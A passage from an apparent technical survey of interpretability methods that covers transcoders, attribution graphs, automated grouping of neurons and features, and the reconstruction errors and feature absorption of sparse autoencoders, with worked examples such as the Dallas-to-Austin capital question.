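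In each model, this circuit shares over 85% of its features with the circuit for prepositional phrases, so the models treat the two constructions in much the same way. But the researchers chose the threshold to keep the number of features to label manageable. The resulting circuits have 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma 2 2B, and both have a faithfulness of only 0.21. These labelled circuits are much less complete accounts of the behaviour than the larger circuits in the table.

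### Why connections through an MLP are hard

The edge score describes how strongly one feature affects another on particular inputs. A rule that holds for every input would be more useful. The weight between two neurons in consecutive layers of a simple network is such a rule, but SAE features don't provide one when an MLP lies between them.

The MLP's neurons are the obstacle. A small increase in the source feature changes every neuron that reads its direction, and the target feature reads a mixture of what those neurons write. If neuron $j$ again reads with $k_j$ and writes $v_j$, the effect per unit while the target is active is

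$$\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial f_s} = \sum_j (e_t \cdot v_j)\; \sigma'(k_j \cdot x)\; (k_j \cdot d_s).$$

The dot products are fixed, but the middle factor, the slope of the neuron's nonlinearity, depends on the input. For a ReLU neuron, the slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't, and whether the neuron is active depends on everything else in the stream.

Suppose the source connects to two neurons with a weight of 1 each, and the neurons connect to the target with weights of 2 and −2, respectively. The source then excites the target when only the first neuron is active, inhibits it when only the second is active, and has no effect when both are. If these three cases are equally common, the average effect is zero, which is correct only when both neurons are active.

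Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAE features typically involve a great many neurons, so fully explaining a single edge may require examining more neurons than anyone could. In their example, a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one input. We can't tell from patching that input whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

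### Transcoders give each connection a fixed weight

A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the whole MLP layer. It receives the MLP's input $x$ and learns to produce the MLP's output:

$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i,$$

with the training objective

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

These are almost the equations of an ordinary ReLU MLP. A transcoder is in effect a much wider MLP in which few neurons are active at once, and its features correspond to that MLP's neurons. Each feature has its own nonlinearity.

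To derive the weight of a connection, consider a target feature in a later layer. Before the ReLU, its value is $e_t \cdot x + c_t$, where $x$ is now the residual stream at that layer. An earlier MLP's output is one of the terms that add up to this stream. If we replace it with the transcoder's output, it becomes a sum over features, and source feature $s$ contributes

$$\text{edge}(s \to t) = z_s \times (d_s \cdot e_t).$$

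The activation $z_s$ changes with the input, but the dot product depends only on the two features, so we can compute it once and reuse it for every input.

Suppose the source's decoder vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the target's encoder vector is (1, 2, −0.25). Their dot product is 0.6 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.4. On an input where the source has an activation of 5, the edge weight is 5 × 0.4 = 2. On another input where its activation is 1.5, the edge weight is 0.6.

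The edge gives the source's contribution before the ReLU, which can differ from its effect on the target's activation. Suppose the target also receives 0.3 from other parts of the model, and its constant $c_t$ is −1.5. On the first input, the target's value before the ReLU is 2 + 0.3 − 1.5 = 0.8, so it is active. Ablating the source would lower the target's activation from 0.8 to 0, a smaller drop than the edge's value of 2. On the second input, the value before the ReLU is 0.6 + 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.6, so the target is inactive even though the edge is positive.

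An attention head can also carry a feature from an earlier position $j$ to the current position $i$. The edge then becomes

$$A_{ij} \times z_s \times \big(e_t \cdot W_O W_V\, d_s\big),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight and $W_O W_V$ is the transformation it applies to what it copies. The last factor is again the same for all inputs. The attention weight isn't, and Dunefsky and colleagues take it as given instead of explaining it.

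"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" compared transcoders with SAEs in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. With the same number of active features, the transcoders preserved the models' predictions at least as well as the SAEs did. The learning rate was chosen by testing on transcoders, however, and a different one might have improved the SAEs. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, the researchers found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, so transcoders made the connections clearer without making the features less interpretable.

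### Reading the fixed weights

Researchers can also use the fixed part of the formula to study a feature without looking at any text. They take the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary to see which tokens would directly activate it. For one early feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

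To test how far this could go, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a feature in the ninth layer does without seeing the input text. They traced its activation on one input back to earlier features and identified those from their weights. The earlier features suggested that the current token was a semicolon, that a surname and a year came just before it, and that there was an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the ninth-layer feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the text that activated it most and found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

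They also compared transcoder features with MLP neurons on prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 37. They ranked the units of one important MLP layer by how much their activations varied across such prompts, and ablated all but the top-ranked ones. When they kept fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. Adding the 24th feature made performance much worse, apparently because it promotes all two-digit endings about equally. The comparison covers only one layer and one task, and ranking units by their effect on the answer might have selected better neurons.

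Fixed weights become harder to use when there are millions of features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined the weights between features in an 18-layer language model at Anthropic. Many of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens, so these weights had no effect on the model's behaviour, at least in that sample. The researchers attribute such weights to interference, since all the features share one residual stream and their directions inevitably overlap.

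One remedy is to scale each weight by how often the two features are active together. Writing $E$ for the average over many tokens, the adjusted weight is

$$\frac{E[z_s z_t]}{E[z_t]}\,(d_s \cdot e_t).$$

The adjusted weight is zero for features that are never active together, and many more of the strongest connections made sense after this adjustment. But the adjustment also hides inhibition. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection matters.

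### Features that write to many layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same feature may reappear in many layers. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an 18-layer model should answer "Denmark". Using per-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. They think this happens because the residual stream grows from layer to layer and the model rescales it before each block uses it, so information becomes relatively fainter unless later layers strengthen it.

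A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace such a chain with a single feature. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $z_i^{\ell'}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell'$, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} \sum_i z_i^{\ell'}\, d_i^{\,\ell' \to \ell}.$$

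Training adjusts all the layers together to minimise the total reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The activation function is JumpReLU, which leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The penalty applies tanh, which levels off at 1, to each feature's activation times the size of its decoder vectors. A very active feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is closer to a count of active features.

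The direct weight between two features is now a sum over layers. If a source feature reads at layer 3 and the target reads at layer 6, the source's decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 all reach the target. If their dot products with the target's encoder vector are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the weight is 0.6.

On a similar prompt about capitals, the average path from the input tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but they may not match what the model does. If features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other in turn over several layers, a CLT can hide those steps by connecting directly to the result.

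The additional decoder vectors also mean that CLTs take a lot of computation to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with two million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and that one with five million features for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844 hours.

### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP with the CLT's reconstruction and call the result a replacement model. It keeps the original model's attention layers but uses features in place of MLP neurons. Its output may differ from the original's because small reconstruction errors can build up from layer to layer.

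To study a single prompt, the researchers correct these errors and hold some of the model's other computations fixed:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the denominators it uses to rescale the residual stream.
2. They replace the MLPs with the CLT but keep the recorded attention weights and denominators.
3. At each layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's reconstruction.

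The result is a local replacement model, which exactly matches the original model's activations and output on this prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features capture how the original works. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a straight-line approximation of a curve, which agrees with the curve at one point but may diverge from it further away.

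Fixing the attention weights and denominators makes the interactions between features linear. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own activation function, so a feature's value before that function is the sum of its incoming edges plus any constant. The edge weights are therefore exact for the local replacement model, whereas Marks and colleagues had to estimate the effect of one feature on another by assuming that the model responds linearly.

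These edges form an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Nobody knows which features produced the errors, so the explanation stops when a path leads back to an error node.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges that matter most to the output. They take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and divide it by the total for all edges entering the same node. This gives a matrix $A$ of shares. Adding up the paths of every length gives the influence of each node on every other:

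$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose an output receives an edge of weight 3 from feature P and an edge of weight −1 from feature Q. Their shares of the total absolute weight are 0.75 and 0.25. Half of P's input comes from a token and half from an error node, while all of Q's input comes from the token. The token's influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and the error node's is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

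By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The graph for one prompt had 236 nodes when they kept 95% of the influence and 55 at the default 80%.

People still have to interpret what is left. The 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of the active features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation, but on this prompt all three matter only because the word starts with D. The researchers therefore group them into one "supernode". In the simplified graph, the supernodes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote a letter in the right place, and together they produce "DAG".

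The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, even though its initial is already written and the model must avoid repeating it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the heads attend. The graph leaves out this effect because the attention weights are fixed. Kamath and colleagues later added attention scores to such graphs.

### How closely the graphs match the model

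Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for their 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and an error of 21.7%.

When the largest CLT replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model without error correction, the most likely next token stayed the same in half of the test cases. The researchers tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure. Still, half is a low rate for a substitute for the model, which is why the graphs need error nodes.

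Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that leads all the way back to input tokens, which is 0.625 in the example with P and Q. The score that Ameisen and colleagues call completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors, so a node with some input from errors still gets partial credit. A higher score is better here, and the measure is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit under ablation. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78.

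A graph with few errors could still describe the wrong mechanism, so the researchers also changed features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output responded as the graph predicted. In the acronym example, they reversed the sign of the activations in one supernode at a time. Doing this to either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" supernode weakened the features that promote "DA", as expected.

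When two features are directly connected, these tests are weaker than they seem. The intervention adds or removes the source feature's decoder vectors, which were also used to compute the edge weight, so the target is almost certain to respond as predicted while attention is fixed. Checking whether effects further along the path also match the predictions is a stronger test.

Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured on the second feature after ablating the first. The graphs are therefore a good guide to which features affect each other, but they are less reliable about the size of effects many layers later. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction.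 The resulting changes differed more with each further layer, especially in size.

### Open tools

Researchers can now build these graphs without Anthropic's internal software by using *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library. It computes an attribution graph from a single prompt, displays it for annotation, and lets users change features and observe the effect. By default it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer already make up 95% of the probability. Users can also trace back from the difference between two logits, which suits a task like subject-verb agreement.

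The library doesn't train transcoders, so it works only with models that already have them. As of November 2025, per-layer transcoders were available for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. CLTs, which the library has supported since version 0.2.0 according to Neuronpedia, were available only for Gemma 2 2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Producing a graph for Gemma 2 2B requires a graphics processor with about 15 GB of memory, but users can also generate the graph on Neuronpedia's website without programming.

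Hanna and colleagues used the library to reproduce some of Anthropic's results in Gemma 2 2B, including an intermediate step through "Texas" when the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their library still treats attention patterns as fixed, and each graph explains only one prompt. Combining many graphs into an account of how a model does a whole task remains unsolved, and people still have to label and group most of the features by hand.

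## How does an explanation change when it is told in features?

Two research groups have explained how a language model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one using learned features and the other using neurons. The reasoning has two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model might go through both steps internally, or it might have seen enough similar sentences in training to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

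### The account in features

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They computed an attribution graph using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), looked at the texts that activate each feature, and grouped related features into supernodes. Some groups represent a concept, such as "Texas". Others, whose names begin with "say", make the model more likely to produce a certain word or kind of word next.

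The graph contains several paths to the answer:

- The "Dallas" features, with some help from the "state" features, activate the "Texas" features.
- The "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin", both directly and by activating the "say Austin" features.
- The "Dallas" features also activate the "say Austin" features directly, without going through Texas.

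Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time. To check this in the original model, they inhibited one group of features at a time, setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activations. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but barely affected "say a capital". Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely affected "Texas". With "Dallas" inhibited, the model named other state capitals, and with "say a capital" inhibited, it gave completions that weren't capitals.

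They also replaced the middle step. They identified the features for California from a second prompt, which mentions Oakland instead of Dallas. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

A strong enough injection might produce "Sacramento" even if the model didn't normally rely on a middle step, so the swap is most convincing together with the inhibition results. Some other swaps, where the replacement wasn't a US state, needed larger injections. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring any of these effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit. But this prompt is one of their successes, and they report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

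### The account in neurons

Arora and colleagues studied the same task in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They added up the logits of the five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron whose attribution score was at least 0.5% of that total, except for 12 they excluded by hand. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons.

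A language model had already written 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and the one that best predicted the neuron's activations became its description. Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match those of Lindsey and colleagues.

| Group | Number of neurons | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "capital" in English, "capital" in several languages, Washington, D.C. |
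| State | 6 | "state" in English, "state" in several languages, statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston, various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | contexts that involve capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" (one of the three) |

The group names describe what the neurons seem to do on this question, which can differ from what they respond to elsewhere. For example, neither of the "Dallas" neurons is specific to Dallas.

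To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations of all the neurons in a group by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", at least one multiplier changed the model's top answer, and the new answers fitted the groups' supposed roles. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

Several things could explain why the "state" neurons had no such effect. The word "Dallas" may be enough for the model to infer Texas, which would make the word "state" largely redundant. The six neurons may also carry only part of the information about that word, or steering them may have changed the probability of "Austin" but left it the most likely output.

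Arora and colleagues also tested one "say a capital" neuron by itself on all 50 questions. The neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". It has this role when its activation is negative, which is possible because Llama's neurons are gated. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2. On most questions, this was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

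This is good evidence that the model identifies the state before it answers, and that a single neuron strongly affects whether it then names the capital. It doesn't show that the neuron has only one function, because every question in the test was about capitals.

Arora and colleagues find the match with the groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku striking, but it is less so because they already knew the six categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. The steering results are better evidence, since most of the groups could have failed that test and only one did. The account leaves out the other 234 neurons that passed the attribution threshold.

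### What features add

The two studies used different models, prompts and selection methods as well as different units, so we can't attribute every difference between them to the units. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They built graphs of both transcoder features and neurons for the same 100 questions in the same model, Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini then described the nodes and grouped those that seemed relevant to the question.

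GPT-5 mini placed 60.2% of the features in a group but only 21.6% of the neurons. The average feature graph contained about 45 features, 27 of them in groups, while the average neuron graph contained about 148 neurons, 32 of them in groups. For the question about the state containing Burlington, the feature graph had a "Vermont" group and the neuron graph didn't. For a question about Wilmington, Delaware, the neuron graph lacked the Philadelphia and New Jersey groups that appeared in the feature graph.

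Neurons can have descriptions too, but in this comparison fewer of them had one that helped to explain the answer. Part of the gap may come from the larger number of neurons per graph, since the additional neurons are less influential and may be less relevant. There was no "Vermont" group among the neurons, but information about Vermont may still be spread over many neurons whose descriptions don't mention it.

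Useful names make the edges easier to understand. From an edge between "Texas" and "say Austin", we can explain that the model favours Austin because it has identified the state as Texas. In Llama, an edge from neuron 3093 in layer 21 to neuron 4876 in layer 31 would connect the same two groups. Its weight would measure how strongly one neuron influences the other, but we would have to interpret both neurons to explain why. If a feature's label is wrong, the explanation will be wrong too.

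Features can also separate paths that run through the same neurons. Suppose later layers read two numbers from an MLP's output, one for "Texas" ($T$) and one for "name a capital" ($C$). Two gated neurons produce them:

$$n_1 = \tfrac12 (T + C), \qquad n_2 = \tfrac12 (T - C), \qquad \text{output} = n_1 (1, 1) + n_2 (1, -1) = (T, C).$$

On the Dallas question, let $T = C = 2$. Then neuron 1 has an activation of 2 and neuron 2 has an activation of 0. A neuron graph would have one active node with edges to both "Texas" and "name a capital". A transcoder could produce the same output with two features, each with an activation of 2, that write along (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two paths would then have separate nodes.

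Removing the "Texas" feature would leave "name a capital" intact, while ablating neuron 1 would remove both features. To remove only "Texas" by editing neurons, we would have to lower neuron 1 to 1 and set neuron 2 to −1. We couldn't do this by scaling the neurons' activations, because neuron 2 starts at zero. Neuron 2 also wouldn't appear in a graph of the neurons active on this question.

Marks and colleagues used features to find two mechanisms behind what had looked like one. They automatically sorted text into clusters according to how Pythia-70M predicts the next token, and traced a feature circuit for each cluster. One cluster consisted of sequences that count upwards, such as numbered steps. Some features in its circuit handle succession in general, from 1 to 2 or from A to B. Others respond to a repeated pattern, such as an "A" that was followed by "3" earlier in the text. Together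 they lead the model to predict "4" after the next "A".

Finally, features allow more specific tests. If we suppress "Texas", the model should stop answering "Austin" and perhaps name another capital. If we replace "Texas" with "California", it should answer "Sacramento". Researchers could try the same swap with neurons by copying activations from the Oakland question, but they would risk copying whatever else those neurons represent. In the Dallas experiment, Arora and colleagues only scaled the neurons' existing activations.

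### Grouping the nodes

In both accounts of the Dallas question, people decided which nodes to group and what to call the groups. According to Patel and colleagues, fully annotating a graph can take a researcher one to two hours. These choices also shape the explanation. The reasoning looks like two steps because "Dallas" and "Texas" are separate groups, and someone who merged them would draw a diagram with one step.

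After grouping the Dallas neurons by hand, Arora, Wu and colleagues tried to automate the work. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that groups neurons by what they do in the circuit. For each neuron and prompt, the system computes one list of numbers for how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and another for how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token.

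These lists can include influences that researchers miss when they look only at the text around the token where a neuron is most active. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the preceding eight tokens accounted well for neurons' activations only in the first three layers.

To compare two neurons on a prompt, the system computes the cosine similarity of their input lists, $p$, and of their output lists, $q$. It replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean:

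$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2pq}{p + q}.$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.6, the similarity is 0.72. If $q$ is instead −0.5, meaning that the neurons respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, the similarity is zero, whereas an ordinary average of $p$ and $q$ would be 0.2. The system averages the similarity over all the prompts on which both neurons appear in the circuit. A clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into groups, with the number of groups chosen by a person.

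With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposing effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. But the groups were poorly separated. Their silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly distinct clusters and around 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. So the boundaries between groups are partly chosen for convenience, even when an algorithm sets them.

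The system also writes the labels. One language model proposes descriptions of a group, and another tries to predict the group's scores from each description. On eight groups that people had made for the Dallas circuit, predictions from the system's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true input scores, against 0.78 for an expert's descriptions. For the output scores, the correlations were 0.81 for the system and 0.65 for the expert. However, the system had an advantage because it kept the best of 20 descriptions, judged by the same kind of measure used in this comparison.

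Arora and colleagues then ran the process on the capital questions, with 64 groups. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Ablating a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%, much as ablating the single "say a capital" neuron had on most questions. Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", the first word of another state capital, to 22.1%. Ablating most of the other groups had little effect. The label "Dallas Texas" covers both the city and the state, so this group alone doesn't show the two steps that people had separated by hand.

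The system also worked on a problem without ready-made groups. A prompt about forgotten pills led Llama to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its responses. The system used about 150 variants of the prompt to group the neurons involved. Ablating a group of 13 neurons, which the system labelled "pills safety redirect", raised the rate of harmful advice to 88%, but it also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%. Another group of 23 neurons responded to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt. Doubling their activations raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%, and ablating them lowered it to 12%.

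Patel and colleagues take a simpler approach. They give GPT-5 mini a description of each feature, the prompt and the model's three most likely answers. GPT-5 mini proposes groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest to them, and then merges or removes groups that don't help. This costs about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

On 100 questions about the capitals of states and countries, the method found a group for the middle step 97 times. In two of the three failures, the graph contained suitable features that GPT-5 mini had missed, and in the third it contained none. GPT-5 mini could guess the middle step from the question, but it was instructed to name groups from the feature descriptions. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability that Gemma 2 2B assigned to the correct capital, and doubling their activations raised it.

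Addition was much harder. Earlier work had found that a language model can add using two parallel paths, one that works out the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues tried about 200 addition prompts, and only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to things like a particular digit or the plus sign.

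Yet these groups did well on a common test of interpretability. Given a group's description and ten features, a language model picked out the one that belonged to the group 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The test measures whether a group's members have something in common, so a group can pass without helping to explain how the model being studied computes its answer.

The method lets researchers look through many graphs for something unexpected. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model rate them, and looked at ten themselves. In one of the two they found interesting, Gemma 2 2B completes "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Many of the active features relate to rivers, although the sentence doesn't mention water, and the model then continues with "of the Flathead River". The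 researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. Removing the river features would test whether they influence the choice of "Fork".

A third approach groups features by experiment. The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* grew out of several days of annotating the Dallas graph by hand. The method is to propose concepts that may matter, measure how well each feature matches them, and group features by similar behavior rather than similar labels.

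### Removing gender from a profession classifier

If people can understand the features in a circuit, they can also decide which ones a model shouldn't use. Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier that labels the subject of a short biography as a professor or a nurse. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by using gender alone. They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

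The researchers built one classifier on Pythia-70M and another on Gemma 2 2B by training a linear layer on the model's activations. They traced the feature circuit behind each classifier's decisions and judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia-70M and 43 of the 46 in Gemma 2 2B to be irrelevant to a person's profession. Many of the irrelevant features had to do with gender, such as those that promote words associated with women. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero and retrained the linear layer on the same biased data.

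In the table, "profession" is the classifier's accuracy on the balanced test, and "gender" is how often its answer matches the person's gender. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% on the second measure.

| | Pythia-70M, profession | Pythia-70M, gender | Gemma 2 2B, profession | Gemma 2 2B, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Rejected features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
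| Rejected features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Same number of random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Same number of "neurons" ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

After ablation and retraining, both classifiers were about as accurate as ones trained on balanced data. The improvement was largest for the groups the original classifiers handled worst. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 89.0% in Pythia-70M and from 18.2% to 92.9% in Gemma 2 2B.

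Marks and colleagues wanted to repeat the experiment with people judging neurons, but gave up because almost none were interpretable enough to judge. They instead used the balanced data to select the neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. This gave the neuron method an advantage, since the people who judged the features had no such data. Ablating the selected neurons helped somewhat in Pythia-70M and made the Gemma 2 2B classifier slightly worse. They explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession, so ablating them damaged both predictions.

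As in the agreement experiment by Marks and colleagues, these "neurons" are mostly arbitrary coordinates, so we can't conclude from the result whether people could have judged the hidden units of the MLPs, or removed gender by ablating them. The result also doesn't show that a circuit is necessary. Marks and colleagues also trained a classifier that could use only the similarity between the model's representation of a biography and a set of concept vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, this classifier scored 90.2% on profession and 50.1% on gender. It did better than ablating the rejected features without retraining, but worse than ablating them and then retraining.

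## What do feature circuits leave out or distort?

A feature circuit describes a model using a dictionary of features that researchers trained separately, so flaws in the dictionary become flaws in the circuit. Researchers have looked for these flaws by checking what dictionaries fail to reconstruct, when their features are active, and how closely two dictionaries for the same model agree. Some have concluded that circuits need a different kind of unit.

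### What the reconstruction misses

Error nodes keep a feature circuit numerically exact without explaining anything. This omission matters more because the errors are partly predictable from the model's activations, unlike random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied 329 published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each autoencoder, they fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activations. On new text, the maps accounted for 15 to 72% of the variance in the errors.

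A linear map can predict the error caused by a missing feature, but no map could predict noise unrelated to the activations. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary has a feature for the first coordinate only. The error is then (0, 4), and for any activations $(a, b)$ it is $(0, b)$, which is a linear function of them. So the predictable part of the error probably contains features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. As this explanation would suggest, that part shrinks as dictionaries grow.

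The unpredictable part of the error is more of a problem. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant for a fixed number of active features, even as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were slightly harder to describe. These differences are small, but they suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features.

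Both parts of the reconstruction error affect the model's output. Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. Engels and colleagues report that later studies, which used more realistic random changes, found that reconstruction errors do no more damage than random changes of the same size. An earlier result, based on less realistic changes, had suggested that they do more.

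A better encoder doesn't solve the problem. Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's feature directions but used a slower search to decide which features should be active. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. They had more success with autoencoders from earlier parts of the model, whose outputs predicted up to about 10% of the total error in one layer. A circuit could use such predictions to give its error nodes some incoming edges, but most of the error would remain unexplained.

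### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary, one general feature often turns into several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B where one might expect a single feature for tokens that start with L. One responds to a lowercase "l" and the other to a capital "L". This split does little harm, since a researcher can find both features and treat them as a group.

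Absorption is a more serious form of splitting, in which a general feature does not activate in some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates in its place. Chanin and colleagues studied it by asking models for the first letter of a word, after examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". The correct answer is known for every word, so missed cases are easy to detect.

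In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It detects such tokens fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. But it does not activate on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects the S in the model's activations. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its activation is about five times as large, so the two features add about the same amount of the S direction to the residual stream. On "short", ablating feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant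 effect.

An autoencoder learns this because of the sparsity penalty. Let $s$ be the unit vector for "starts with S" and $t$ a perpendicular unit vector for everything else about "short". The activation vector is $s$ for a typical S word and $s + t$ for "short". With one feature for each direction, "short" activates two features, with a total activation of 2.

Now let the general feature read along $s - \delta t$ and still write $s$, while the specific feature reads along $t$ and writes $t + \delta s$. Here $\delta$ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. On an ordinary S word, only the general feature is active, with an activation of 1. On "short", the general feature has an activation of $1 - \delta$ and the specific one has an activation of 1, so together they write

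$$(1 - \delta)\,s + (t + \delta s) = s + t.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, but the average total activation is

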